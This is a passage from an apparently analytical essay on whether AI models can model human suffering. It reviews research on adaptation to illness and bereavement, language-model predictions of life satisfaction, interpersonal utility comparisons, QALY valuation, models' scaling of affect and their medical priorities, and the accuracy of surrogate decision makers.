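Riis and colleagues think the main cause is that people fail to foresee adaptation, the partial or full return of wellbeing over time after a change. Another possible cause is that someone imagining dialysis thinks about the machine and the diet, and forgets that patients also watch television and see their friends. Earlier studies gave this explanation less support.

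### Locked-in syndrome

Adaptation may be possible even after a far worse injury. Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows a stroke in the brainstem, leaves people fully conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Many can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, sent 168 members of a French patients' association a questionnaire to complete with the help of carers. On its main scale, +5 stood for the best period of the patient's life before the injury and −5 for their worst period ever. Of the 65 patients who gave usable answers, 47 rated their present life at 0 or higher. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18.

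The true proportion of happy patients is probably lower than reported. People who skipped the questions about wellbeing tended to have more pain, the unhappiest may not have replied at all, and some may not have wanted to complain in front of a carer. But even if all the other 103 members were unhappy, the 47 would still make up 28 per cent of the total. Carers and relatives underestimate these patients' quality of life, according to a review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*.

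Only about half of the happy patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Some may have been content with their lives without wanting to prolong them, and others may have been less happy than they said. Either way, a model that correctly predicted a patient's rating could still be wrong about which treatment the patient would choose.

Patients who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy, perhaps because they had adapted or because the unhappiest had died sooner. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a study that surveyed the same 39 patients in 2007 and 2013. Nearly three-quarters reported a stable or better quality of life the second time. This suggests that good ratings can last, but the study also leaves out anyone who died between the surveys.

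How long adaptation takes matters for the cancer patient who cannot speak or signal. Bruno and colleagues think that wellbeing may take up to a year to settle after an injury like hers, and their patients had been locked in for a median of eight years. With palliative treatment alone, she would probably die within about six months, perhaps before she had adapted to the effects of her stroke. If chemotherapy gave her several years, she would have time to adapt, and a model that ignored adaptation would undervalue those years. But if the model assumed that people adapt at once, it would underestimate her distress in the coming weeks.

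### Whether patients have lowered their standards

Patients may rate their lives highly because they have come to use the scale differently. Someone who has been on dialysis for years might call an afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person who felt exactly the same would call it "slightly pleasant". Suppose that $R$ is the patient's rating, $P$ is a healthy person's prediction, and $F$ is the rating a healthy person would give if they felt just as the patient does. Then the gap between rating and prediction has two parts:

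$$R - P = (R - F) + (F - P).$$

The first part is a difference in how people use the scale, and the second is a mistake about how the patient feels. In the dialysis study, the whole gap was 0.70 − (−0.38) = 1.08. If lower standards explained all of it, the patients' average mood would have been slightly unpleasant by a healthy person's standards, although the patients rated it as fairly pleasant. Riis and colleagues can't rule out a difference in scale use, but they doubt that it explains the gap. In earlier work, some of them had found that the gap grew when the points on the scale were defined more clearly. It should have shrunk if patients and healthy people were just reading vague labels differently.

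A related problem is that patients may rate their lives by comparison with other patients. Locked-in patients were therefore given a scale on which they compare the present with their own past. However, people who become disabled may remember their earlier lives as happier than they were, which would make their present ratings too low.

A person's standards can also fall because what they want has changed. A man who used to run marathons may now care mostly about his garden and enjoy it greatly. A hedonist would say the man is as well off as he feels. A desire theorist has to decide whether the man's new wants count as much as his old ones, and an objective list theorist may think he has lost something important however content he is. Riis and colleagues accept that healthy people may fear illness for its effects on their achievements or identity as well as their mood. Healthy people can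 therefore be wrong about patients' moods without being wrong about their welfare.

### Correcting for adaptation

Thinking about adaptation can change healthy people's judgements. In *The impact of considering adaptation in health state valuation*, Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel (2005) asked 359 people to compare programmes that would save healthy people with programmes that would save people with paraplegia. Half first did an exercise about their own ability to adapt emotionally to bad events, including paraplegia. These participants placed a higher value on saving people with paraplegia than the others did. They also valued people who already had paraplegia and people who would newly develop it almost equally, while the other participants distinguished much more between them.

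A hospital could give a language model a similar reminder. But the experiment tested whether people's judgements changed, not whether they became more accurate, and people can overestimate adaptation. In two studies by Peeters, Smith and colleagues, people with new disabilities expected their wellbeing to improve significantly but later reported little improvement.

Surveys that follow the same people for years also give mixed results. According to a review quoted in *Bumps on the Treadmill*, Richard Lucas used two large national surveys that tracked people for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and found very little adaptation. People officially certified as completely disabled were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than they had been before. But *Does Happiness Adapt?*, which also followed people over time, found evidence that they do adapt to disability.

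The dialysis study compared patients with other people rather than with their own past, so it could have missed a fall in wellbeing if the patients had started out happier than average. People may also adapt better to some conditions than to others, in which case a model that assumed equal adaptation to every condition would correct some errors and create new ones.

### After the death of a spouse

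People recover from bereavement in very different ways. In *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief*, Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues (2002) studied 205 people whose husband or wife died. The researchers had interviewed them before the death, usually a few years earlier, and measured depression again 6 and 18 months after it. About 90 per cent of the group followed one of five patterns.

| Pattern | Share | Before | 6 months | 18 months |
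|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | 45.9% | Low | Low | Low |
| Chronic grief | 15.6% | Low | High | High |
| Common grief | 10.7% | Low | High | Low |
| Improvement after the loss | 10.2% | High | Low | Low |
| Chronic depression | 7.8% | High | High | High |

Only about one person in nine showed common grief, in which depression rises and then fades, though researchers had thought this was the typical reaction. Six months after the death, the resilient people reported some grief symptoms, such as yearning for the dead person, but their scores were about half those of people with chronic grief.

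In an earlier survey of bereavement researchers and clinicians, 65 per cent thought absence of grief usually came from denial or inhibition, and 76 per cent believed grief could be delayed. But only eight of the 205 people studied showed delayed grief, and the resilient people had not been colder or less happily married than the others. A model trained on the professional literature of the time would probably have learned the experts' mistakes. A widow who grieved hard for a year could not have corrected those mistakes from her own experience either, because she would have known only one pattern of grief.

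Facts about people's lives before the death helped predict how they would react. Those who developed chronic grief had been more dependent on their spouses than the resilient group, and those who improved had been in the unhappiest marriages. A model would need this sort of information about a widow to predict her reaction.

Estimates of how common resilience is depend partly on the statistical method. Infurna and Luthar reanalysed data on people who had lost a spouse, divorced or become unemployed in *Resilience to Major Life Stressors Is Not as Common as Thought* (2016). Earlier researchers had sorted people into groups with similar patterns of change, assuming that levels of adjustment varied by the same amount in every group and that everyone in a group changed in the same way. When Infurna and Luthar dropped these assumptions, resilience was no longer the most common pattern. Galatzer-Levy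 and Bonanno replied in *It's Not So Easy to Make Resilience Go Away* (2016) that many studies had identified such patterns, and that resilience was almost always the most common.

How resilient people appear also depends on what researchers measure. In a 13-year study of 421 people who lost a spouse, summarised in NEJM, 66 per cent were resilient in life satisfaction but only 19 per cent in negative feelings. Just 8 per cent were resilient on all five measures. A model could therefore predict a widow's life satisfaction correctly and still miss much of her suffering.

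Surveys in Germany have measured people's life satisfaction every year since 1984. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty years of these data and could not rule out complete adaptation to widowhood, although they found little sign that men adapted to unemployment. *How Spousal Bereavement Shapes Life Satisfaction* (Ghose, Krämer and colleagues, 2023) compared people widowed in the 2000s and 2010s with those widowed in the 1980s and 1990s. In the later group, life satisfaction fell less before the death and recovered faster afterwards, though there was some evidence of a sharper drop around the death itself. A model that learns from older accounts of widowhood may therefore underestimate the life satisfaction of people widowed now. The average age at the spouse's death was about 66 in this study, so its results are little help in predicting the life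 satisfaction of a mother whose nine-year-old son has died.

### How models estimated life satisfaction in 64 countries

*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could predict people's life satisfaction from facts about their lives. The researchers used survey answers from 64,000 people, 1,000 in each of 64 countries, to write a profile of each person, including their income, health, religion and trust in government. One profile might describe a woman in Brazil, aged between 25 and 34, who had finished secondary school, worked full time, was in good health and rated her freedom at 7 out of 10. The models then had to predict how satisfied each person was with their life, from 0 to 10, without seeing anyone's real answer.

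They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. These were mostly small models even at the time, and all four are now well out of date. For comparison, the researchers used linear regression, which multiplies each fact about a person by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted rating, each $x$ is a fact such as the person's income level, and each $b$ is a weight. The researchers chose the weights that best fitted the real ratings of 80 per cent of the people, then used them to predict the ratings of the other 20 per cent.

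The regression's mean absolute error was 1.37 points. The language models' errors were 15 to 31 per cent larger, ranging from 1.57 points for GPT-4o mini and Llama to 1.80 for Gemma. The researchers compared the models with statistical methods, not human judges, so the results do not show whether a doctor or social worker would have done better with the same profiles.

Every method made its largest errors on people who rated their lives at 4 or below. This is partly unavoidable when a profile leaves out much of what matters. If $\bar{y}$ is the average rating and the profiles account for a share $k$ of the variation between people, the best linear predictions for people whose real rating is $y$ will average about

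$$\bar{y} + k(y - \bar{y}).$$

Suppose the average rating is 7 and the profiles account for 30 per cent of the variation. The average prediction for people who rated their lives at 2 would then be 5.5. The language models showed this pattern more strongly than the regression did, so missing information is probably not the only cause. A charity that used such predictions to find the most miserable people would overlook many of them.

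To see where the models went wrong, the researchers compared how strongly each fact affected the predicted and real ratings. The models correctly predicted that poor health and unemployment go with lower life satisfaction, but they exaggerated both effects. They also overstated the importance of education and of believing in democracy, and understated the effects of income and of feeling free to run one's own life. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), notes that Claude, unlike the other models, did not overstate the importance of education.

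The models also made countries look too similar. After the researchers adjusted for people's circumstances, countries' average life satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below that of the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models predicted that most countries would be within half a point of the United States. They missed the unusually high satisfaction reported in Mexico, Colombia and Peru, and predicted only slightly low satisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe.

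The models' errors tended to be larger in poorer countries with less internet access, which produce less of the text that models learn from. For instance, income affects life satisfaction more in less developed countries, but the models predicted nearly the same effect everywhere, underestimating it in less developed countries and overestimating it in more developed ones.

### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

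Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on how similar things are in language. To test this, they gave the models fake research papers about things that no real text could have linked to life satisfaction. In one example, the papers linked listening to unicorn voices with higher life satisfaction and having a dinosaur companion with lower satisfaction. They then wrote five descriptions that moved gradually in meaning from one to the other and asked the models to predict the life satisfaction of people who fitted each description. They did this with four pairs of invented facts.

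The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama changed smoothly from one end of each series to the other, although the papers had not mentioned the steps in between. When the researchers swapped which end was good and which was bad, the pattern reversed. Fake papers on unrelated subjects did not produce this pattern. Claude's predictions changed only slightly, and the change could have been due to chance.

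The researchers conclude that the models follow associations in language and lack conceptual understanding. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain. A person who had read the same papers and knew nothing else about unicorns might also have guessed that the effects would change gradually. The steps in between had no correct answer, so the models' predictions for them were not mistakes. Generalising this way does cause mistakes when people write about two facts in similar ways but the facts have different effects. For example, people often write about education as a form of success, but it has little connection with life satisfaction among people with similar incomes and health.

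In another experiment, the researchers tried to correct Claude's prediction that people in four African countries would be about as satisfied as Americans in similar circumstances, or more so. They added a statement that average life satisfaction is usually lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Claude's errors for those countries became substantially smaller, although its predictions were still too high. Its predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, even though the statement was not about them. Anyone who corrects a model in this way would need to check its predictions for other groups too.

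### Whether models repeat healthy people's mistake

The models exaggerate the harm of poor health, which looks a lot like the mistake healthy people make about dialysis. Healthy people write a lot about illness in novels, news reports and advice columns, and much of it presumably assumes that serious illness makes people miserable. Models that learn from this writing may learn the mistake too. This is a hypothesis, because the 64-country study did not compare what healthy and ill people write. Pataranutaporn and colleagues make a similar suggestion about unemployment, whose psychological harm is a prominent theme in Western writing.

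Other explanations are possible. Ill people write about their illnesses too, and they may write most in the worst months, before they have adapted. A model may also give too much weight to whatever stands out in a short profile, just as a healthy person imagining dialysis may think mainly about the machine.

Researchers could fairly easily begin testing the hypothesis by giving a model the description of dialysis that Riis and colleagues used and asking it to predict patients' average mood. A prediction near −0.38 would match what healthy people imagined, and one near 0.70 would match what patients reported. Because the model's training data may describe that study, the researchers would also need to test its predictions on new patients with other conditions. To find the source of an error, they could then train one model on text by people who have a condition and another on text by people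 who do not.

### Missing feelings or missing data

The regression has no feelings either, yet it made smaller errors than the models, which suggests that a lack of feeling didn't cause the models' errors. It did better because it learned from the ratings of about 51,000 people. Those people were rating their own lives, so the regression did depend on human experience, but it needed only their answers. The healthy people in the dialysis study did have feelings, and their average prediction was still wrong by more than a point on a scale that spans four points, an error they could have corrected by reading the patients' ratings.

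The models might have done much better with the same 51,000 profiles and ratings. A fairer test would be to train a language model on them and see whether it still exaggerated the harm of poor health. The experiment with Claude suggests that data can help, since a single statement reduced its errors without giving it any feelings.

Even the regression was wrong by 1.37 points on average. A human judge's feelings might help reduce some of this error, but part of it is probably noise in the ratings, since people give different answers to similar questions about their lives. Another part comes from events that surveys rarely record, such as a recent bereavement. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that language models should not replace asking people directly, which is reasonable when people can answer.

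The silent cancer patient and others in her condition cannot answer a survey, so a regression would have no ratings from people like her. The closest group who can answer is probably locked-in patients who can blink. But in the French survey, patients who had recovered some speech were more likely to be happy, which suggests that communication itself matters. Since she can't communicate at all, a model that relied on locked-in patients' ratings would probably overestimate her wellbeing.

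## Comparing and weighing one harm against another

Two patients are in pain, and the specialist pain nurse has time to see only one tonight. A model predicts that a visit would lower the man's pain rating from 8 to 6 and the woman's from 5 to 2. Even if both predictions are right, they do not show who would get more relief. Going from 8 to 6 may be a bigger change in feeling than going from 5 to 2, and the woman may call a pain 5 that the man would call 8. To weigh one patient's relief against the other's, someone needs to know how much each patient's pain would change, on a scale that means the same thing for both.

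### Levels, differences and sizes

Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility, where a person's utility is roughly how much satisfaction they get from their situation. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing people's levels of utility from comparing their gains and losses. Suppose the man is in worse pain but the woman would get more relief. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, would compare how much each would gain and send the nurse to the woman. Someone who follows John Rawls in giving priority to the worst off would compare only their levels and send the nurse to the man. Most everyday comparisons are of gains and losses, as when someone with a spare concert ticket wonders which friend would enjoy it most.

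Even for a single person, an order does not give sizes. Suppose a patient prefers no nausea to mild nausea, and mild nausea to severe. Her doctor offers her two drugs. One always causes mild nausea, and the other is equally likely to cause none or severe nausea. If she chooses the drug with the higher expected utility, and picks the one that always causes mild nausea, then

$$U(\text{mild}) > \tfrac{1}{2}U(\text{none}) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(\text{severe}),$$

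which rearranges to

$$U(\text{mild}) - U(\text{severe}) > U(\text{none}) - U(\text{mild}).$$

If someone prefers certain mild pain to an even chance of no pain or severe pain, the step from mild to severe matters more to her than the step from none to mild. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to build a whole scale from choices like this. Kenneth Arrow and Rawls objected that such a scale only measures people's attitudes to gambling, which they considered morally irrelevant, but Harsanyi disagreed.

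The scale also describes only one person. If $U$ fits all her choices, so does $aU + b$, for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Someone who felt everything ten times as strongly could make the same choices. A learner that had never felt anything could therefore predict every choice the two patients on the ward would make and still not know which would gain more from seeing the nurse, and a doctor who knew only their choices would have the same problem.

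### Whether there is a fact to get right

Some economists have concluded that nobody can make such comparisons. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another. Lionel Robbins became the best-known defender of this view in the 1930s. He thought that saying one person would gain more than another was a value judgement, which no observation could confirm. But in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, an essay reprinted after his death (Robbins, 1997), he called the practical implications of the dispute very slender.

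If the sceptics are right that there is no fact about which patient would gain more, the machine is no worse off than the doctor, because neither can get the answer wrong. Having felt pain would not help the doctor, because comparing her own pain with each patient's would be another comparison between people.

Harsanyi thought that economists and philosophers had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of such comparisons. People often make mistakes when they compare the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life, especially across cultures, but these mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless. He accepted that some cases may be hopeless. If people claim to get intense enjoyment from an obscure kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it or are deceiving themselves.

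### Imagining another life with that person's tastes

Harsanyi's own answer starts from the thought that comparison would be easy if everyone were alike. Each person could then assume that others would get the same satisfaction from a situation as they would themselves. Since people differ, he added a term for the differences:

$$U_i(A_i) = V(A_i, R_i).$$

Here $A_i$ is person $i$'s position, including their health and money, and $R_i$ lists the facts about their genes, education and experience that explain why they get more or less out of that position than others would. The function $V$ stands for the psychological laws that connect the two, and it is the same for everybody. For example, losing the use of a hand may be worse for a pianist than for a singer, but the same $V$ covers both. Nobody knows $V$, so each judge has to estimate it.

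*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* (Adler, 2014) quotes Harsanyi, who describes the method as "imaginative empathy". The judge imagines being in the other person's position with that person's tastes, upbringing and values, and asks what she would then prefer. For example, a doctor who hates being indoors, considering six weeks in bed for a patient who loves reading, should ask how much she would mind it if she loved reading as much as the patient does, not how much she would mind it with her own tastes.

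The equation doesn't require the judge to feel anything. She needs information about the person's position and psychology, and an estimate of $V$, which a learner could base on what many people have reported. The regression in the 64-country study produced a crude estimate of this kind. But it estimated ratings, so it could not separate differences in feeling from differences in how people use the scale.

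Imagination seems to avoid this problem. A judge who imagines both patients' nights can compare her own two reactions directly. This may be the best argument that weighing harms requires experience, since a learner that feels nothing has no reactions to compare. According to *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014), the philosopher Alvin Goldman holds that people make these comparisons by simulating one another, and that the method is reliable.

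There is reason to doubt that this method is reliable. Healthy people who imagined life on dialysis were badly wrong about patients' moods, and a placebo painkiller lowers people's ratings of others' pain as well as their own. The common scale also depends on the judge. If a second judge imagines the same two nights and reacts more strongly to the woman's, the method cannot show which judge is right. Harsanyi assumed that careful judges would agree, but Adler thinks that they may not, and that comparisons should draw on many judges instead of one.

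Adler also argues that nobody can fully carry out the exercise. Some facts about a person, such as who their parents are, may be essential to their identity. If so, a doctor cannot imagine being herself with her patient's parents. A judge might also prefer one life to another for moral reasons unrelated to how well it goes for the person living it. Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy, meaning care and concern for the person. The judge asks which outcome she would want for someone she cared about, without imagining that she is them.

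This weakens the demand for felt imagination but adds a demand for caring, which a learner without feelings may also lack. The learner could still collect judgements from many people who care about those they are judging, and predict what such people would say about a new case. Adler wants a plurality of judges, so the learner could be useful without being one of them.

### Seven healthy years or ten in pain

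Health services have to compare harms every day. A drug that eases severe arthritis may cost as much as one that prevents a few deaths, and a service with a fixed budget may be unable to buy both. Health economists therefore ask people how much life they would give up to avoid a condition, a method called time trade-off.

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference*, describe the standard version. An interviewer asks someone to imagine ten years in a certain state of health, followed by death, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer changes the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two equally good. If that happens at seven years, the value of the state is

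$$H = \frac{7}{10} = 0.7.$$

Full health has a value of 1 and being dead has a value of 0.

Some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state. For them, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and again looks for an equally good life in full health. Suppose someone thinks that four healthy years would be as good as these twenty. Then

$$10 + 10H = 4, \qquad H = -0.6.$$

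This person thinks that ten years in the state would be bad enough to cancel out six years of good health.

The states usually come from the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, each at five levels of severity. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* reports values from interviews with 1,200 adults in 2023. The worst state, with extreme problems in all five areas, had a value of −0.567. Anxiety and depression, and problems with usual activities, reduced the values more than they had in an earlier British set from the 1990s. In *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*, also based on 1,200 interviews, the worst state was valued at −0.733, and pain mattered most. A model that had learned one country's values could therefore give the wrong weights in another country, or in the same country thirty years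 later.

Multiplying the value of a state by the number of years someone spends in it gives quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. With invented numbers, this shows what the doctors of the silent cancer patient would have to weigh. Suppose six months of palliative care have a value of 0.3, which makes 0.15 QALYs, and successful chemotherapy would give her four years. Ignoring the two weeks she would live if it failed, chemotherapy is better if

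$$p \times 4 \times H > 0.15,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $H$ is the value of her life in those four years. If $H$ is 0.5, a chance of 7.5 per cent is enough. If it is 0.8, about 5 per cent is enough, but if it is 0.1, she would need a chance of about 38 per cent. If those years would be worse than death, no chance of success would be high enough.

The method is known to value health states too low, because many people care less about distant years than near ones and so give up the last years of life more readily. If someone gives each year 5 per cent less weight than the year before, seven healthy years are worth about 75 per cent of ten, so a state they valued at 0.7 should be valued at about 0.75.

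Lang and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by making the future more vivid. They asked some of 150 British adults to imagine their lives 10 and 20 years ahead with moderate problems of all five kinds, and to describe where they were, who was with them and how they felt. The others recalled recent events, such as what they had eaten. The groups then valued seven health states, and the imagining made almost no difference to their valuations. This is some evidence that extra imagination adds little to such judgements, at least for people who have already felt pain and low mood.

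Setting death at 0 and full health at 1 for everyone creates a common scale by convention. A year of full health may bring much more happiness to a woman surrounded by friends than to a lonely man, but both years count as 1. Robbins could have accepted such a scale as a decision to count people equally. A learner can apply the scale without knowing what pain feels like.

Manski and Mullahy (2026), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, point out that averaging people's welfare assumes that amounts of welfare are comparable between people. They suggest ranking people by welfare and judging a policy by the welfare of the person at a chosen point, such as a tenth of the way up from the worst off. This rule needs only the order, because stretching parts of the welfare scale would not change who is at that point. It still requires someone to judge who is worse off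 than whom.

### Patients' values or the public's

England, Australia and several other countries use values from the general public, most of whom have never been in the health states they are valuing. The usual justification is that everyone pays for public health care and so should have a say in its spending. Sweden's agency for pricing medicines prefers values from people who are in the health state, because healthy people may not understand what it is like. Patients usually give their own health state a higher value than the public does, as one would expect if people adapt to illness.

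In *Do they just know more, or do they also have different preferences?*, Elliott and Tsuchiya (2022) suggest that the groups might disagree because patients have better information about the state or because they care about different things. There is a strong case for using patients' values if the only difference is that they are better informed. But if they care about different things, using their values alone means putting some people's preferences above others'.

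To tell these apart, Elliott and Tsuchiya looked at whether having one serious health problem changed how people valued a different one. They reasoned that depression gives people no special knowledge of pain, so if people with depression value pain differently, the reason must be their preferences. The data came from a British survey in which people chose between lives that differed in length and health.

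The 53 people in severe or extreme pain did not differ reliably from 96 similar people without it in how they valued states involving pain. But the 59 people with severe or extreme anxiety or depression valued a year with pain 0.26 to 0.39 lower than 130 similar people did, depending on how bad the pain was.

The result for people in pain counts against the claim that judging pain well takes first-hand knowledge of severe pain, but the sample was too small to rule out large differences. When the researchers used the whole survey, people in serious pain thought extreme pain somewhat less bad than others did. The finding about depression is also uncertain, since only two of the four differences were statistically significant. In addition, 15 of the 59 people with serious anxiety or depression were also in serious pain, compared with 7 of the other 130, so some of them did have first-hand knowledge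 of serious pain. Elliott and Tsuchiya themselves urge caution in interpreting the results.

If preferences differ, there may be no single correct value for a model to learn. Someone has to decide whose values the model should use before anyone can judge whether its answers are accurate.

### How models scale what they rate

A language model that gives harms a score may put them in the right order and still get the sizes badly wrong. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They fitted each model's ratings with a curve of the form

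$$\text{strength of feeling} = \beta x^{\rho},$$

where $x$ is the amount of money and $\beta$ sets the overall strength. If the exponent $\rho$ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the feeling. The closer it is to 0, the less the amount matters. The standard estimate for people, which comes from their choices, is about 0.88.

When the models rated each amount in a separate prompt, their exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. They often gave even small amounts strong ratings, which left little room for larger ones. Suppose someone used such a model to score harms one at a time and then added up the scores. A harm ten times larger than another would count $10^{\rho}$ times as much:

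| Exponent | Source | Weight of a harm ten times larger | Small harms needed to outweigh it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Lowest among the models | 1.02 | 2 |
| 0.2 | Illustration | 1.6 | 2 |
| 0.37 | Highest among the models | 2.3 | 3 |
| 0.88 | People's choices | 7.6 | 8 |

With an exponent of 0.2, a hospital using the scores would spare two patients one sleepless night each before it spared a third patient ten. With 0.88, it would take eight patients with one sleepless night each to outweigh the patient with ten. Ten sleepless nights rank above one with every exponent in the table, so a test that checked only the ranking would not detect a wrong exponent.

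The models' scales changed when the models could compare outcomes. When Marks and Vollberg gave two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, all the amounts in one prompt, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. When the models rated amounts one by one but could see their earlier ratings, the exponents fell between these and the original values, at roughly 0.34 to 0.56. An experiment about gains and losses on shares produced the same pattern. Anyone using a model to weigh harms would therefore do better to present the harms together.

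The models also tended to rate gains more strongly than equal losses, and eight of the nine did so clearly when they rated amounts separately. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom, and it rated small gains about four times as strongly as small losses. People doing the same task rate gains and losses about equally, and they usually give losses more weight when making choices. If a model weighed health gains and losses as these models did, a treatment with equal benefits and side effects would look clearly worthwhile.

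Marks and Vollberg suggest that this bias may come from language, since people use positive words more often than negative ones. An older model trained only to predict text showed the bias too. If they are right, the models learned the bias from skewed evidence, and training on people's ratings of losses might correct it.

These results may not apply to suffering. The outcomes were small sums of money, and the models rated how they themselves would feel, not how a user would. The 0.88 figure comes from choices, while the models' exponents come from ratings, so the two are not strictly comparable. A model that sees £1 and £10 together can also make its second rating ten times its first. Grief and nausea don't come with numbers, so it is unclear whether seeing them together would help as much.

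The models' choices differed from their separate ratings. Most of the models usually chose the option with the higher expected value, and they weighted losses only 0.9 to 1.6 times as heavily as gains, compared with 2.25 times in the standard human estimate. A model that chose this way for a loss-averse person would accept gambles that the person would refuse. For example, it might recommend chemotherapy with a high risk of early death to patients who would rather keep the six months they can count on.

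### Trading years of life against other goods

Researchers could test models directly on health-state values by asking them the time trade-off questions and comparing their answers with those of the British and Nigerian public. The models may have learned the published values from their training data, so the test should also include states that nobody has valued yet.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested something similar with whole lives. They wrote 28 life stories and varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. About 2,900 Americans and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since superseded, read pairs of stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The model answered before the human results were public, so it could not have learned them.

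GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choices better than another person's did, with a correlation of 0.33 compared with 0.22. This is partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pairs again four weeks later, they changed about a quarter of their answers.

Predicting how much income people would give up for a longer life is a better test of weighing one harm against another. When GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it valued longevity about 45 per cent more than people did, and avoiding hardship at work about 30 per cent less, though these differences were within the margin of error. When it reasoned before answering, it predicted individual choices slightly better but valued longevity more than twice as much as people did. So a model can get better at predicting which life people will choose while getting worse at estimating how much they value each part of it.

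GPT-5.4 had never lived or feared death, yet its immediate answers came fairly close to people's trade-offs. The study could not test health properly, because people's choices barely changed when they were told that someone had been in good health. Telling the model about a respondent's age, family and attitudes did not noticeably improve its predictions. Its values are therefore those of a typical American, and a particular patient's values could be very different.

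### Models' and doctors' priorities

Doctors must also weigh things that no rating of suffering covers, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 dilemmas to 12 models and 25 American doctors. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. The researchers labelled how each option affected four values that medical ethicists commonly use: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing the individual's good against the public's).

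They then worked out each adviser's priorities from its choices. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, the model they fitted was

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v \Delta_v,$$

where $\Delta_v$ is how much better the first option does on value $v$, and $w_v$ is the weight the adviser gives that value. An adviser that keeps choosing the option that respects the patient's wishes, at the expense of the other values, will have a large weight for autonomy.

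The priorities of eight models fell within the range found among the doctors. For the other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, autonomy carried only 6 to 13 per cent of the total weight, compared with 44 per cent for the doctors as a group. These figures depend heavily on how the cases were labelled. When other doctors relabelled them, the top priority stayed the same for only half the models, although largely the same models were furthest from the doctors. The comparison was only with doctors, and patients might have weighted the four values differently again.

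The models were much more consistent than the doctors. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of the doctors favoured the same option. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about four-fifths of the cases, and it was no less consistent where the doctors were divided. The models' explanations usually mentioned values on both sides, so their consistency was not simply a result of overlooking one side.

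Consistency is useful when there is a right answer, but reasonable doctors disagree about many of these cases. Patients who see different doctors get different views and can ask for a second opinion, but if every hospital used the same model, all patients in a similar position would get the same view. The silent cancer patient has left no wishes to respect, so an adviser's recommendation for her would depend largely on its own priorities. Her doctors could ask several models, or ask one model to make the best case for each treatment, to at least see where the disagreement lay.

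## What acting on another person's behalf requires

Relatives often have to choose treatment for patients who cannot choose for themselves, and hospitals let them without checking how well the relatives understand suffering. Their record is a practical test of the argument's first premise, that acting well for people requires an accurate model of their suffering.

### How often relatives are right

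A surrogate decides for a person who cannot decide for themselves. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards for such decisions. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate tries to choose what the patient would have chosen. Under the best interests standard, the surrogate chooses what is best for the patient's overall wellbeing. People can set out their wishes beforehand in an advance directive, but most never do, and a directive often doesn't cover the situation that arises.

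A man may expect chemotherapy to make him miserable and want it anyway, so substituted judgment requires knowing more than how much a patient would suffer. The first premise is therefore more plausible if it requires the model to represent what the person wants, including how much suffering they would accept for the sake of something else.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates predicted correctly 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

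This is less impressive than it sounds, because if 70 per cent of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who always predicts refusal will be right 70 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the patient.

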